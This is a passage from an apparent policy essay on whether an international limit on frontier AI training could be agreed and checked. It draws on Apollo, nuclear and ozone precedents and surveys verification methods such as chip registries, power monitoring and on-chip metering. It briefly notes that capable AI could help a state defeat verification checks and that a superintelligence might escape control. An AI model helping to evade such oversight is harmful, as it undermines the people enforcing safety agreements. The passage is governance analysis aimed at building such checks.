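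Kennedy's motives were also mixed. According to slides published by the National Academies, he looked for various ways out of his commitment, and Apollo became central to his legacy after 1963. A joint mission would have saved money and reduced the embarrassment of losing. His death then made the national programme harder to abandon, but other projects cannot plan on such an accident.

The rivals did cooperate in other ways. In January 1967 they signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. The treaty limited what either country could do if it won, but did not restrict the race. The two countries did not fly a joint mission until 1975, when an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The United States had won the race by then, and Haigh notes that NASA used spare Apollo hardware. If AI followed the same pattern, the United States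 and China would build something together only after one of them had reached superintelligence.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Reviewers blamed poor wiring, a flawed escape system and the pure oxygen in the cabin. NASA stopped crewed flights for 20 months. It had the money, the expertise and the authority to prevent the accident, so the fire is a fair test of whether culture matters inside an institution.

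The flight controller Gene Kranz, quoted by Haigh, recalled telling his team that they had been too eager about the schedule and had ignored problems they saw every day: "Not one of us stood up and said, 'Dammit, stop!'" His account suggests that the norms of AI developers matter too. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, but that right protects nobody if the staff are too committed to the deadline to use it.

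A 2026 forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, describes how NASA investigated the Apollo 1 fire, redesigned the spacecraft and changed how people raised safety concerns. It concludes that halting to do this helped NASA reach the Moon. On that basis, it proposes that an independent body should be able to stop an AI developer from moving to the next level of capability, that outside evaluators should get at least 60 working days with each frontier model, and that developers shouldn't let a model help build the tests used to evaluate it.

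The proposals are sensible, but some of the history behind them is wrong. The post says that NASA never redefined a milestone to suit the schedule, but when the lunar module was late in 1968, NASA changed the plan for Apollo 8 and sent the crew around the Moon instead of testing the module near Earth. The post also says that the Soviets kept going after their failures, but they stopped crewed flights for about 18 months after Soyuz 1 crashed in April 1967 and killed its pilot, and for much of 1967 and 1968 neither side flew a crew.

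After the fire, NASA changed the cabin, the wiring and its habits at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the landing 30 months later. The new habits didn't last. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who warned about seals on the booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger, and seven people died. The post reports that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA was the same agency and had procedures for raising objections, so a safety culture evidently needs upkeep as well as an initial shock.

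NASA also had a reason to stop that an AI developer may lack. Its carelessness harmed it directly, because the fire killed its own astronauts and threatened its programme. In the worked example, direct harm to the careless party adds to x, whereas a disaster that would affect everyone does not. A good internal culture is therefore more important for AI than it was for Apollo, and harder to maintain.

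### Why the Moon was the easier problem

After the Moon landings, critics began to ask why the country that had achieved them couldn't also end poverty or fix the traffic. The economist Richard Nelson took up this question in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). He wanted to know why a rich society that could reach the Moon did so badly at educating children in its poorest city districts.

Nelson examined three popular answers, that government needed better policy analysis, better organisation or more science. He thought each had some merit but none was sufficient. A Moon landing changes little in most people's lives, so few have a strong reason to obstruct it, and engineers broadly know how to do it. Reforming schools or cities takes money, status or control away from some people, and the experts don't know what works. Returning to the subject in 2011, he put more weight on the second difficulty,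 that practical know-how has advanced much faster in some fields than in others.

A coordinated limit on AI training would cost the leading companies a great deal and would either preserve one country's lead or give it away, so some powerful companies and governments would lose from it. There is also no tested method for getting two rival powers to give up a technology that each thinks could be decisive. Making AI safe has fewer natural opponents, but it may depend on scientific discoveries that can't be scheduled.

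Haigh complains that people misunderstand what a moonshot was. He was responding to Google's research division X, which called itself a moonshot factory but dropped a cargo airship because the first one would have cost $200 million. He describes Apollo as a project to do something "absurdly expensive and difficult once", with no direct economic return. It did fairly little to advance science. He thinks a quarter of the money would have done more good at the National Science Foundation, though he doubts politicians would ever have spent it there.

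Haigh contrasts Apollo with ARPANET, which received less than a thousandth of Apollo's funding. ARPANET started with four connected sites and grew as its users found new purposes for it, above all email. By the time he wrote, about half the world used its descendant, the internet, while nobody had walked on the Moon since 1972. An institution for AI would have to keep working and adapting for decades, so in this respect ARPANET is the better model. Belfield's agency resembles ARPANET in that it would begin with testing and add inspections later.

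ARPANET is also an imperfect precedent. Each new site joined because the network was useful to it, and none had to give up an advantage over a competitor, so it is a good example of how to grow an institution that people already want.

The New Atlantis calls the Apollo programme "a magnificent disaster" for anyone who hoped it would open up space. In its haste, NASA built giant rockets that it could use only once, and Johnson spread the work across the South to bring industry there. After the race ended, politicians kept the centres open for the jobs, and NASA kept its expensive methods. A body that governments design in a hurry to win a race would probably be badly suited to enforcing a long halt afterwards.

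*The moon-shot technology we need is political will*, a blog post about climate change, quotes a related objection that problems such as cancer and the climate "demand more than a single mission accomplished". The same is true of restraint in AI, which no single event like the Moon landing can complete. Even after a year in which nobody builds an uncontrollable system, the same work has to be done again the next year.

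### An Apollo programme for clean energy

In June 2015 several prominent British scientists and economists, including David King, Nicholas Stern and Martin Rees, launched the Global Apollo Programme to Combat Climate Change, an attempt to organise international research into clean energy. They wanted round-the-clock clean energy to become cheaper than coal within ten years. Each country that joined would spend 0.02 per cent of its GDP on publicly funded research, and a joint committee would publish a technical roadmap every year.

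The proposal copied several of Apollo's strengths. Its target had a date, anyone could check it against market prices, and most of the technology already existed. But the proposed spending was only a twentieth of Apollo's as a share of economic output, and no single agency would direct the work.

Governments created Mission Innovation at the Paris climate conference in November 2015 instead of setting up the programme under that name. Twenty countries, including the United States, China and India, promised to double their public spending on clean energy research within five years. Each country chose its own baseline and priorities and faced no penalty for missing the target. Spending rose, but the group fell well short of doubling it. Mission Innovation began a second phase in 2021, organised around joint projects such as clean hydrogen.

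Meanwhile, solar and wind power became cheaper than power from new coal plants in much of the world, though supplying it around the clock remained harder. Mass production in China and years of subsidies explain much of the fall in price, so the pledge probably deserves little credit.

The result is mildly encouraging for AI on one point, because it suggests that rivals will promise to fund the same research if each expects to benefit, without waiting for trust or cultural change. An agreement to fund safety research might be about as easy to get, and about as loosely kept. But Mission Innovation asked countries to do more of something useful to themselves, whereas a limit on frontier training would require them to do less. In the terms of the worked example, F was zero for Mission Innovation, which hardly mattered because no country gained much by cheating.

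### Which position Apollo supports

Apollo supports the interests view of what moves governments more than it supports the other views. Within six weeks, fear of a rival led the US government to commit to the programme without public enthusiasm, and the same rivalry defeated Kennedy's attempts to share it with the Soviet Union. Realists would have predicted both. The history is also evidence against waiting for the public to change its mind first, though it is weaker evidence against the idea that government elites must change theirs.

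A narrower lesson for people who want a treaty is that some of the obstacles to inspection are engineering problems that money and a deadline can solve. Each Apollo guidance computer used about 5,000 simple chips, and Haigh reports that this demand helped bring the price of a chip down from around $1,000 to about $20, years before chips were competitive for most uses on the ground. Governments could similarly lower the price of monitoring hardware by ordering it in bulk before any treaty required it. They could also set a goal like Kennedy's, for example that by 2030 an inspector should be able to tell within a day whether a data centre is training a new model.

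The United States or China could begin that work alone, but neither could make the other admit inspectors. The desire to beat a rival, which led the United States to fund Apollo, would give both countries a reason to keep inspectors out.

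## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

The better inspectors could detect violations, the less rivals would have to trust each other. If inspectors could reliably detect a forbidden training run, the United States and China could sign an agreement while still suspecting each other. Otherwise, each government would have to trust the other to comply, and compliance would depend mostly on shared norms. People who want a treaty first and people who want cultural change first therefore disagree partly about a technical question, how well compliance can be checked.

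Inspection can work without being perfect. In the worked example, with a penalty of 5 and a weak norm worth 0.3, restraint is always the better choice once the chance of catching a racer passes 34 per cent. Between 14 and 34 per cent, the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. But a state that thinks a single successful violation could destroy it will want a much higher chance of detection.

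### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- The developer trained and ran its declared models in the way it says.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the agreed rules, for example by passing a safety test.
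- The declared work accounts for all the computing done in known data centres.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

The system is only as good as the weakest of these checks, because anyone trying to cheat would target that one. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They think states could eventually check all four claims in six largely independent ways, but much of the technology still has to be built or properly tested.

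The readiness column below draws on their work and on Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of the technical options.

| Means | What inspectors learn | Readiness | Access a state must grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Near | Ownership records and spot checks |
| Satellites and power readings | That a large data centre exists and is busy | Usable now, but imprecise | None for satellites; electricity data for power readings |
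| On-site inspection | What hardware is there, and whether seals are intact | Usable now | Entry to sensitive commercial and perhaps military sites |
| Sensors and network taps | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Early tests | Foreign equipment in its data centres |
| On-chip metering | How much computation each chip has done | Years away | Monitoring circuits inside its own chips |
| Whistleblowers | False declarations and hidden sites | Usable now, with uncertain results | Private contact between its staff and inspectors |

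### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, because hidden sites are hard to detect. Chips are easiest to register at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips below 14 nanometres, a category that includes the most advanced chips. Chips bought before a registry existed would be harder to account for.

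A chip can also help to prove where it is. Trusted servers at known locations send it a coded question and time the answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Inspectors still wouldn't know from this what the chip was computing.

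Electricity use reveals only the biggest sites. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, which is easy to overlook. Belfield thinks a frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Satellites would almost certainly detect a site that large, but neither satellite images nor power readings can be used to distinguish AI training from climate modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

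### Checking a training run

Inspectors could start visiting data centres without new technology, although visits take a lot of staff and leave gaps in between. Working out what the chips are doing is harder. In cloud data centres whose operators cooperate, software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Researchers have only recently begun testing such methods against operators who don't cooperate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a laboratory test in which a sensor clamped to the power supply of a single AI chip detected nearly all undeclared training, usually within seconds, provided the inspectors began with an honest recording of the permitted work. Monitoring a data centre with 100,000 chips would be much harder.

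Inspectors could check how a developer trained a model by repeating part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model during training and keep a record of the data. Inspectors would choose a stretch between two copies, rerun it on computers that both sides trust, and compare the result with the later copy. If the declared runs proved genuine and accounted for all the computing the site could have done, the site would have had no capacity left for a secret run.

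Repeating an AI calculation exactly is hard, partly because AI chips round numbers, and adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the answer. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles to repeating the work of a deployed model and suggest a fairly simple fix for each, such as using whole-number arithmetic. Exactly repeating a frontier training run at a reasonable cost is still a research problem.

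Rivals may also distrust the chips that do the checking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going into and out of a group of chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to analyse the record.

On-chip metering would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults and aren't secure enough for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure mechanisms, and that widespread use would take another 4 years. A government would also have to accept foreign-approved circuits in its own chips, and some designs would let outsiders switch those chips off.

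### People who know

Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees. Researchers would notice a false statement about a model, while builders, suppliers and accountants might know about an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues propose that each state regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the inspectors, where they could report violations. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the state couldn't tell who had reported one.

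Rewards for whistleblowers could help too. The American financial regulator awarded them about $600 million in 2023. But its programme operates under a government that wants the information, whereas an AI treaty would ask governments to let their scientists speak privately to foreigners about national security. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes fairly simple to start, but don't know how well they would work against a state with a small, loyal team.

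Several weak methods of detection can together be strong enough. If whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies each had an independent 15 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 39 per cent, above the 34 per cent in the worked example. The real figure would probably be lower, because all three depend to some extent on the same people talking.

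### Systems already in use

A developer that runs its own model can keep records, and inspectors can rerun a sample of them to confirm which model produced the answers. Testing only the public product would miss private uses, such as military ones.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can keep track of every copy. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, had more than two million public models by 2025, and people can run compressed versions of some on ordinary computers. Rules about who trains the largest models are therefore much easier to verify than rules about how people use AI.

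Companies are starting to accept some outside checks. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. These audits could train people to carry out such checks, but China has little reason to rely on auditors hired by American companies.

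### How ready the technology is

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by purpose (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and rates how ready each one is. Some fall into more than one category, depending on the version.

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, cloud billing records, export controls |
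| Near-term | Needs engineering, but no fundamental research | Chip registry, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of how a model was trained, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several governments have signed electronically |

The main finding is that the methods that would give the most assurance of compliance with a treaty are mostly the least mature, while those available now mostly suit a government regulating its own companies. The most important missing methods would take about 6 to 8 years or more to develop and put into wide use. Ansari thinks chip-making might stay concentrated enough for a few governments to require new chip features only until about 2032 or 2036. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, an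 8-year schedule would end in 2034, after the earlier of those dates.

The mismatch is smaller than it first looks, because Ansari also rates physical inspection, chip registries, power monitoring and supply-chain controls as well suited to a treaty, and states could use all of these now or fairly soon. States lack a way to see what chips are computing without exposing commercial and military secrets. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and secret research may be further ahead.

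The two treaty designs would be hard to verify for different reasons. Belfield's licensing system covers few companies, but inspectors would have to confirm that each company carried out the training run the regulator approved, which relies more on immature technology. Under MIRI's prohibition, inspectors would have the simpler task of checking whether anyone is doing large-scale training at all, but they would have to check far smaller clusters, so verification would depend more on finding every chip.

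### The compute pause button

In the terms of Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a "Compute Pause Button" is a system that would stop anyone from training a model above a set amount of computation. It has three parts:

- **Technical:** caps on the operations a chip can perform, licences that chips need to keep working, limits on connecting chips, and locks on which models they can run.
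- **Traceability:** a world registry of chips, records of each change of owner, monitoring of key materials, and identity checks on customers.
- **Regulatory:** export controls and limits on chip production.

They compare the system to taxation. A tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors later look for fraud. Similarly, governments would set a compute limit, chips and sellers would block most violations in advance, and inspectors would look for the rest.

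Al Ramiah and colleagues say credible mechanisms already exist, although they accept that some, particularly changes to hardware, aren't ready. They also compare the three parts to the legs of a tripod that would probably fall if one were missing. Ansari's ratings suggest that the technical part is missing, since secure operation caps and hardware licences still require research. The other two parts could come sooner, but a pause would then depend on people obeying the rules and inspectors catching those who didn't.

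### How a compute threshold ages

A limit on computation becomes outdated as developers learn to use less of it to train equally capable models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that efficiency had improved by a factor of 22,000 in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. This is close to the commonly used figure of 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year.

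Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because it thinks models trained with that much computation could be dangerous. If training efficiency triples every year, then after three years a developer can train an equally capable model with a twenty-seventh as many operations, or 3.7 × 10²⁴. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, the developer needs 4.6 × 10²³ operations after three years.

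| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed to finish in two months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 49,000 |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6,100 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 230 |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 50 |

(The last column assumes, as before, that chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed.)

Scher and colleagues thought intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000 H100 chips but would struggle to find fewer than 100. Whether a dangerous training run would still be easy to find in three years therefore depends on how quickly the computation it needs falls, and nobody knows that rate well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a check that looked for newer models matching older ones with less computation. The results ranged from a 2-fold to a 400-fold reduction per year, with a median of about 10-fold, and the paper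 calls the method quite unreliable.

Progress may also be uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gain to a few design changes, above all the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It finds much smaller gains at small scales, perhaps 20-fold over ten years for runs of 10¹⁶ operations. If that pattern holds, small hidden clusters may benefit less than the table implies. But a single discovery could make a threshold obsolete almost at once.

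Regulators don't agree on which way a threshold should move. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to cover only a few companies, like Belfield's, has to rise, while one meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If computation keeps growing at that rate and efficiency triples each year, two thresholds that started equal would be about 3,400 times apart after three years. Ansari cites one proposal to raise the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ tenfold and another writer who thinks efficient models have made it obsolete.

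Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts use broad tests of ability to revise the limit, lowering it when a new model matches an older one with less computation. They want a substantial safety margin because such tests are still imprecise. A margin is also needed because the limit would fall only after someone had made the more efficient model. If the limit were reviewed once a year and efficiency tripled each year, the limit would have to start at a third of the level considered dangerous. Even then, it would not account for improvements that come after training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

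### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors count material by comparing a plant's records with their own measurements. They also use seals and cameras between visits, take samples that can reveal undeclared work, and study satellite images. The IAEA's basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

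Chips are easier to count than plutonium in some ways. They are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, whereas a plant that processes plutonium handles it as liquid and powder, so the measurements never match exactly. Few factories can make advanced chips, and large groups of these chips need a lot of power.

Unlike nuclear material, AI chips aren't radioactive, so border detectors can't pick them up, and they don't leave particles for inspectors to find months later. Weapons-grade uranium is suspicious wherever it turns up, but a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

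The nuclear comparison does suggest a realistic standard. A determined person can break an IAEA seal, but inspectors should be able to tell. Ansari argues that AI hardware likewise needs to show signs of tampering rather than withstand every attack. A state might secretly alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be extremely expensive. Unlike nuclear technology, AI could itself help a state defeat the checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that designing checks that withstand highly capable AI may be very difficult.

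### What perfect verification would leave unsettled

If inspectors could see every operation on every chip, the fear of secret cheating would largely disappear, and governments would no longer need engineers to report violations out of conscience. Governments would still have to agree on a penalty and be willing to impose it, so part of the argument for cultural change would still apply. Most of the realist argument would also still apply, because even a perfectly verified freeze would preserve one country's lead.

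Even if compliance could be checked, people would still disagree about the danger. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can confirm that a developer stayed below a limit without knowing whether the limit makes anyone safer. MIRI would still want a halt, and AI Now would still object to organising policy around superintelligence. Gomes's concern that poorer countries would lose access to advanced AI would also remain.

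Better verification would strengthen the case against a central world body, since a government or agency that can monitor all computing has enormous power over everyone who uses it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which explores how to check limits on research itself, acknowledges that people could misuse verification.

Governments haven't tried the methods that already work, and missing technology doesn't explain why. On 10 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described planned talks with China on superintelligence. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models, and said they had agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither step would let one country's inspectors into the other's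 data centres, although inspectors could begin visits with today's tools.

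## Whether norms or institutions came first in earlier cases

Governments have also had to choose between building institutions first and changing norms first with other dangerous technologies. If culture has to change first, a shared norm should have preceded every institution that worked, whereas if institutions have to come first, some inspectorate should have worked before people shared the norm it enforced. The order may also have mattered less than whether powerful states gained from the agreement.

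### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority and eventually destroy its own weapons. The plan had failed by the end of the year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the episode as a rare moment when influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on a new weapon.

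The idea predated the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to negotiate with the Soviet Union before an arms race began. After Hiroshima many scientists and some officials took up the idea, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. In March 1946 a committee advised by Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, finished the most detailed American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

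The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, so that anyone else found running one would obviously be cheating. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the report as relying on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

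The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added penalties to it. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded that no great power be able to veto them. In terms of the worked example, he was trying to raise both the penalty, F, and the chance of catching a cheat, p. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

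Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with the prohibition before the institution. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. Each side proposed the order that favoured it. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone had inspected the Soviet Union. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that this asked Moscow to reveal its uranium and its scientific progress, the only bargaining advantages it had, before Washington decided whether to continue.

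In October 1945, 67 per cent of Americans wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 per cent wanted the Security Council to control them. A month earlier, about 70 per cent had opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have it. People can therefore want a weapon never to be used without accepting the institution that might prevent its use.

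Neither government expected to give up much. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Americans had lost whatever hope they had of an agreement by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. A newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* records that the commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

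Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. The cause most relevant to AI is that the Soviet Union would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its own survival. Secrecy also kept American officials from thinking clearly. In January 1946, military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that assumed 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also relied partly on "denaturing" uranium so that it could fuel reactors but not bombs, which turned out not to work.

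The case counts against the idea that what is missing is a good design, since the United States had one. It also counts against starting with the public, because a popular wish for restraint did not sway either government. It fits the interests view best, though it is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have changed the outcome. One state also held a monopoly in this case, whereas several private companies are close to the AI frontier.

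### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The next attempt required much less of states. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would spread peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA began work in July 1957. Both superpowers joined, since neither had to give up a weapon or open its military plants. In its early years the agency inspected only the plants and materials that states had put under its safeguards.

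At that point there was no firm norm against more countries acquiring the bomb. Britain had tested one in 1952, France was working on one, and Sweden was considering it. The norm developed after the agency was founded. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China followed in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material.

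The agency was therefore more than a decade old before it got its most important job. This is the best precedent for starting with a modest institution and letting its authority grow, as functionalists would recommend. But that authority grew on terms that suited powerful states. The treaty let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, although they promised to pursue disarmament. The superpowers also benefited from having fewer nuclear rivals.

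Hatz reports the view that the 1968 treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Once a country can certainly retaliate, extra warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which further advances in AI would add little strategic value. If they are right, the United States and China may never reach a point where each has enough AI capability, and the condition that made the 1968 treaty possible would be missing.

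President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. It is uncertain how much credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves, since American security guarantees also gave allies less reason to build a bomb. The treaty's inspections had a serious gap. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member in good standing, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with a stronger inspection agreement in 1997, but it could do so only because Iraq had not finished its bomb.

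### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) argued that deterrence cannot fully explain this and that a norm against using such weapons helped. She defines the taboo as the shared belief that nobody may use nuclear weapons first. This belief is distinct from the record of non-use, which could come from fear of retaliation or from luck.

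In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) traces how the belief that nuclear weapons should not be used spread. American leaders in the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's most senior military officer, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. Peace movements, states without nuclear weapons and the United Nations campaigned against this acceptance, while the US government resisted every attempt at a ban. Tannenwald thinks a tentative taboo had appeared before the superpowers reached their stalemate in the 1960s, so the stalemate cannot have created it.

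Agreements then strengthened the norm. States set up nuclear-free zones, and the nuclear powers declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each agreement added a forum where a government would have to defend a decision to use the bomb. But the nuclear powers have never accepted a legal ban on its use. Although 122 states supported the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

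The nuclear taboo is the strongest historical case for putting norms first, since it spread without an inspectorate and against the wishes of the most powerful state. It shows less about AI, though, partly because nobody needs an inspector to notice a nuclear explosion, so p was already close to 1. The taboo also covers using the weapons rather than building them, whereas people who fear that a superintelligence could escape control need a norm against building it. The taboo never stopped anyone from building nuclear weapons. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the number of atomic and hydrogen bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, while the taboo was forming.

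Critics doubt that the nuclear taboo is very strong. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Press, Sagan and Valentino, asked Americans whether they would favour a nuclear or a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda target. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. The paper concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and cares mostly about what works.

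*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews the replies. Carpenter and Montgomery reran the experiment with questions about law and ethics and found that norms against killing civilians did reduce support. Pauly studied Cold War war games and found that the officials and experts playing them worried about looking like warmongers. The public may therefore hold the norm weakly while the people who would give the order hold it more firmly, or at least fear what others would think.

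Goddard and Larkin also warn that if people object to nuclear weapons mainly because they kill civilians, a small, accurate weapon may seem acceptable, and a sincere moral argument could justify its use. A norm against AI that people "cannot control" has the same weakness, since a developer can always claim to have its system under control.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Many Americans gave up CFC sprays before the law required it, and the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden restricted them in the late 1970s. Britain and France, which had large producers, resisted limits. A norm against CFC sprays therefore existed in some of the important countries but not in others.

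The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research but required no cuts in CFC use. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said it would support international limits. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and committed its members to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members tightened it to require a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries comply.

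The protocol has no international inspectorate. Members report their own production and trade, and they may not trade controlled substances with countries outside the agreement, which made staying out expensive. Independent scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so an AI agreement could not rely on self-reporting in the same way.

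The main states also gained. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's long-run benefits to the United States would be over a hundred times the cost, mostly because of the skin cancer deaths it would prevent. The country would have benefited from cutting its use even if no other country had. In the worked example, this is like a payoff from restraint that doesn't depend on what the rival does. Members have phased out almost all the original chemicals.

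Ozone protection is the clearest case of norms and institutions strengthening each other. Early concern produced a weak treaty, and better evidence led to a stronger one. The stronger treaty created a market for substitutes, which gave companies a reason to support further cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI agreement could similarly make safer methods profitable. But advanced AI might give a country a lasting military advantage, which ozone-depleting chemicals could not.

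### Biological and chemical weapons

Chemical and biological weapons are close to a natural experiment, because states condemned both together and then inspected only one. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war. It didn't ban owning them, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones. That made agreement easier. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, making or storing these weapons but provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

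The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat until President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Members tried to add an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheating and expose commercial and defence secrets.

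The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit weapons sites and ordinary chemical plants. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this treaty as one of the models for their compute pause.

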